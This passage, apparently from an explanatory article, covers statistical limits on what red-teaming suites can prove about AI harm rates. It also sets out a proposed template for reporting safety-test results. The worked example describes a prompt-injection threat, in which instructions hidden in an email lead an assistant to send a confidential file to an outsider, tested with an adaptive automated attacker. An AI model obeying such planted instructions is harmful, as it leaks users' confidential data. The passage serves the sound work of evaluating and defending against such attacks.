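Seven of the eight suites are large enough to support the claim in the first row at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough at 1 in 1,000. Even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure would not halve the odds if the harm rate were below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should use other kinds of evidence for any catastrophic harm that may be this rare, but does not assert that any particular one is.

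A single failure can also count in a model's favour. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, AdvBench should produce about five harmful answers. Getting only one is about seven times as likely if the model's rate is half that. The failure therefore refutes a claim that the model never gives harmful answers, but not a claim that it rarely does.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the number of prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%, so an apparent improvement between models on a suite of that size may be luck.

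Two further problems make the limits less reliable than they look. First, many prompts are variations on a few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each template has ten prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Test prompts also differ from what people normally type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of wording, the suites' prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The limit of 0.57% therefore does not apply to ordinary conversations. It might still apply to real attacks, which the suites are meant to imitate, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the suites with.

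The audit uses only the number of prompts from each suite, and its harm rates are assumptions. One suite measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so the results do not rank the suites by quality. They show that suites of this size can support claims about common harms but not rare ones.

### Nine disclosures and a reporting template

Outsiders can make these calculations only if developers publish the counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result came with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests, and none came with the information needed to judge how far the tests depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary. The newest document dates from May 2025, so reporting may have improved since.

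Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt, at 95% confidence. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of answers, out of 1,640, that were judged more harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to users because they receive individual answers.

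Kaur proposes a template that developers would complete for each model and each category of harm before they cite an empty result in a safety case. It has 22 fields, which fall roughly into five groups:

- the harm, the threat and the method of testing
- the trial unit, the number of trials and failures, and how far the trials depend on each other
- the detection rates for an unsafe system (*q₁*) and an acceptable one (*q₀*)
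- the resulting likelihood ratio, and the ratio that the developer needs for a release decision
- the claim that the result supports, and how well it carries over to real use, reworded prompts and new kinds of attack

A developer should already have most of this information, except the two detection rates, which require extra campaigns on reference systems. For very rare harms, the developer would state that no feasible number of tests can support the claim and name the other evidence that does.

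The template has no entry for the search budget, the repairs that developers made after earlier failures, or the field data that would show the claim to be false. A safety case under UL 4600 would need all three. Developers could add them without changing the rest of the template.

### A completed example

Suppose a developer wants to release an email assistant that can read incoming messages and send files. An attacker could hide instructions in a message to make the assistant send a confidential file to a stranger. To test for this, the developer runs an automated attack program against the assistant in a synthetic mailbox. The program writes a message and revises it based on the assistant's response, up to 2,000 times per campaign. The developer runs three campaigns, each from a fresh start, and none finds a leak.

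For the positive control, the developer runs 30 campaigns on an older version known to leak, and 27 of them find the leak. Another 30 campaigns target a restricted version that cannot send files outside the company. The grader still reports a leak in three of them, because it sometimes mistakes a message that mentions a file for one that contains it.

A short version of the template might then look like this, with three added fields marked by an asterisk:

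| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider because of instructions hidden in an email |
| Method | Adaptive automated attacker, text only |
| Search budget* | Up to 2,000 attempts per campaign, stopping at the first reported leak |
| Trial unit | One campaign |
| Result | 3 campaigns, no leaks |
| *q₁* | 90%, and at least 76% at 95% confidence |
| *q₀* | 10%, and at most 24% at 95% confidence |
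| Likelihood ratio | 0.0014 from the measured rates, 0.031 from the cautious limits |
| Ratio needed for release | 0.01, for even starting odds and an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay |
| Similarity to real use | Synthetic mailbox, with no data on real attacks |
| Other kinds of attack | Not tested: images and attacks spread over several emails |
| Valid for* | The release candidate, until the developer changes the model, its tools or its filters |
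| Field indicator* | Attempts to send confidential files to outsiders that the mail server blocks, per million emails |

The attempts within a campaign depend on each other, so the developer cannot treat all 6,000 as independent trials and claim an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt. On their own, three campaigns that found no leaks show only, at 95% confidence, that the next campaign has less than a 63% chance of finding one. Nearly all the strength of the result comes from the comparison with the older version.

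With the cautious limits on the detection rates, the ratio is 0.031, which is too high for release. The measured rates give 0.0014, well below the threshold of 0.01, but each rate comes from only 30 campaigns. A fourth empty campaign would bring the cautious ratio just below 0.01, and the developer may run one as long as the safety case reports the outcome either way. More campaigns would not help against a weakness that this attacker never finds. The restricted version also reveals only false alarms, so the true *q₀* may be higher if the attacker can make an acceptable assistant leak in very contrived situations.

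The three campaigns support the following claim:

> Three independent campaigns of up to 2,000 text-only attempts each, run in a synthetic mailbox, found no email that made the release candidate send a confidential file to an outsider. This result lowers the odds that the candidate leaks as readily as the older version by a factor of at least 32.

The chance that the candidate leaks this readily falls from an assumed 50% to about 3%. The developer cannot use this result to claim that the assistant "resists prompt injection" or to give a leak rate per email. The result does not yet justify the release under the developer's own rule.
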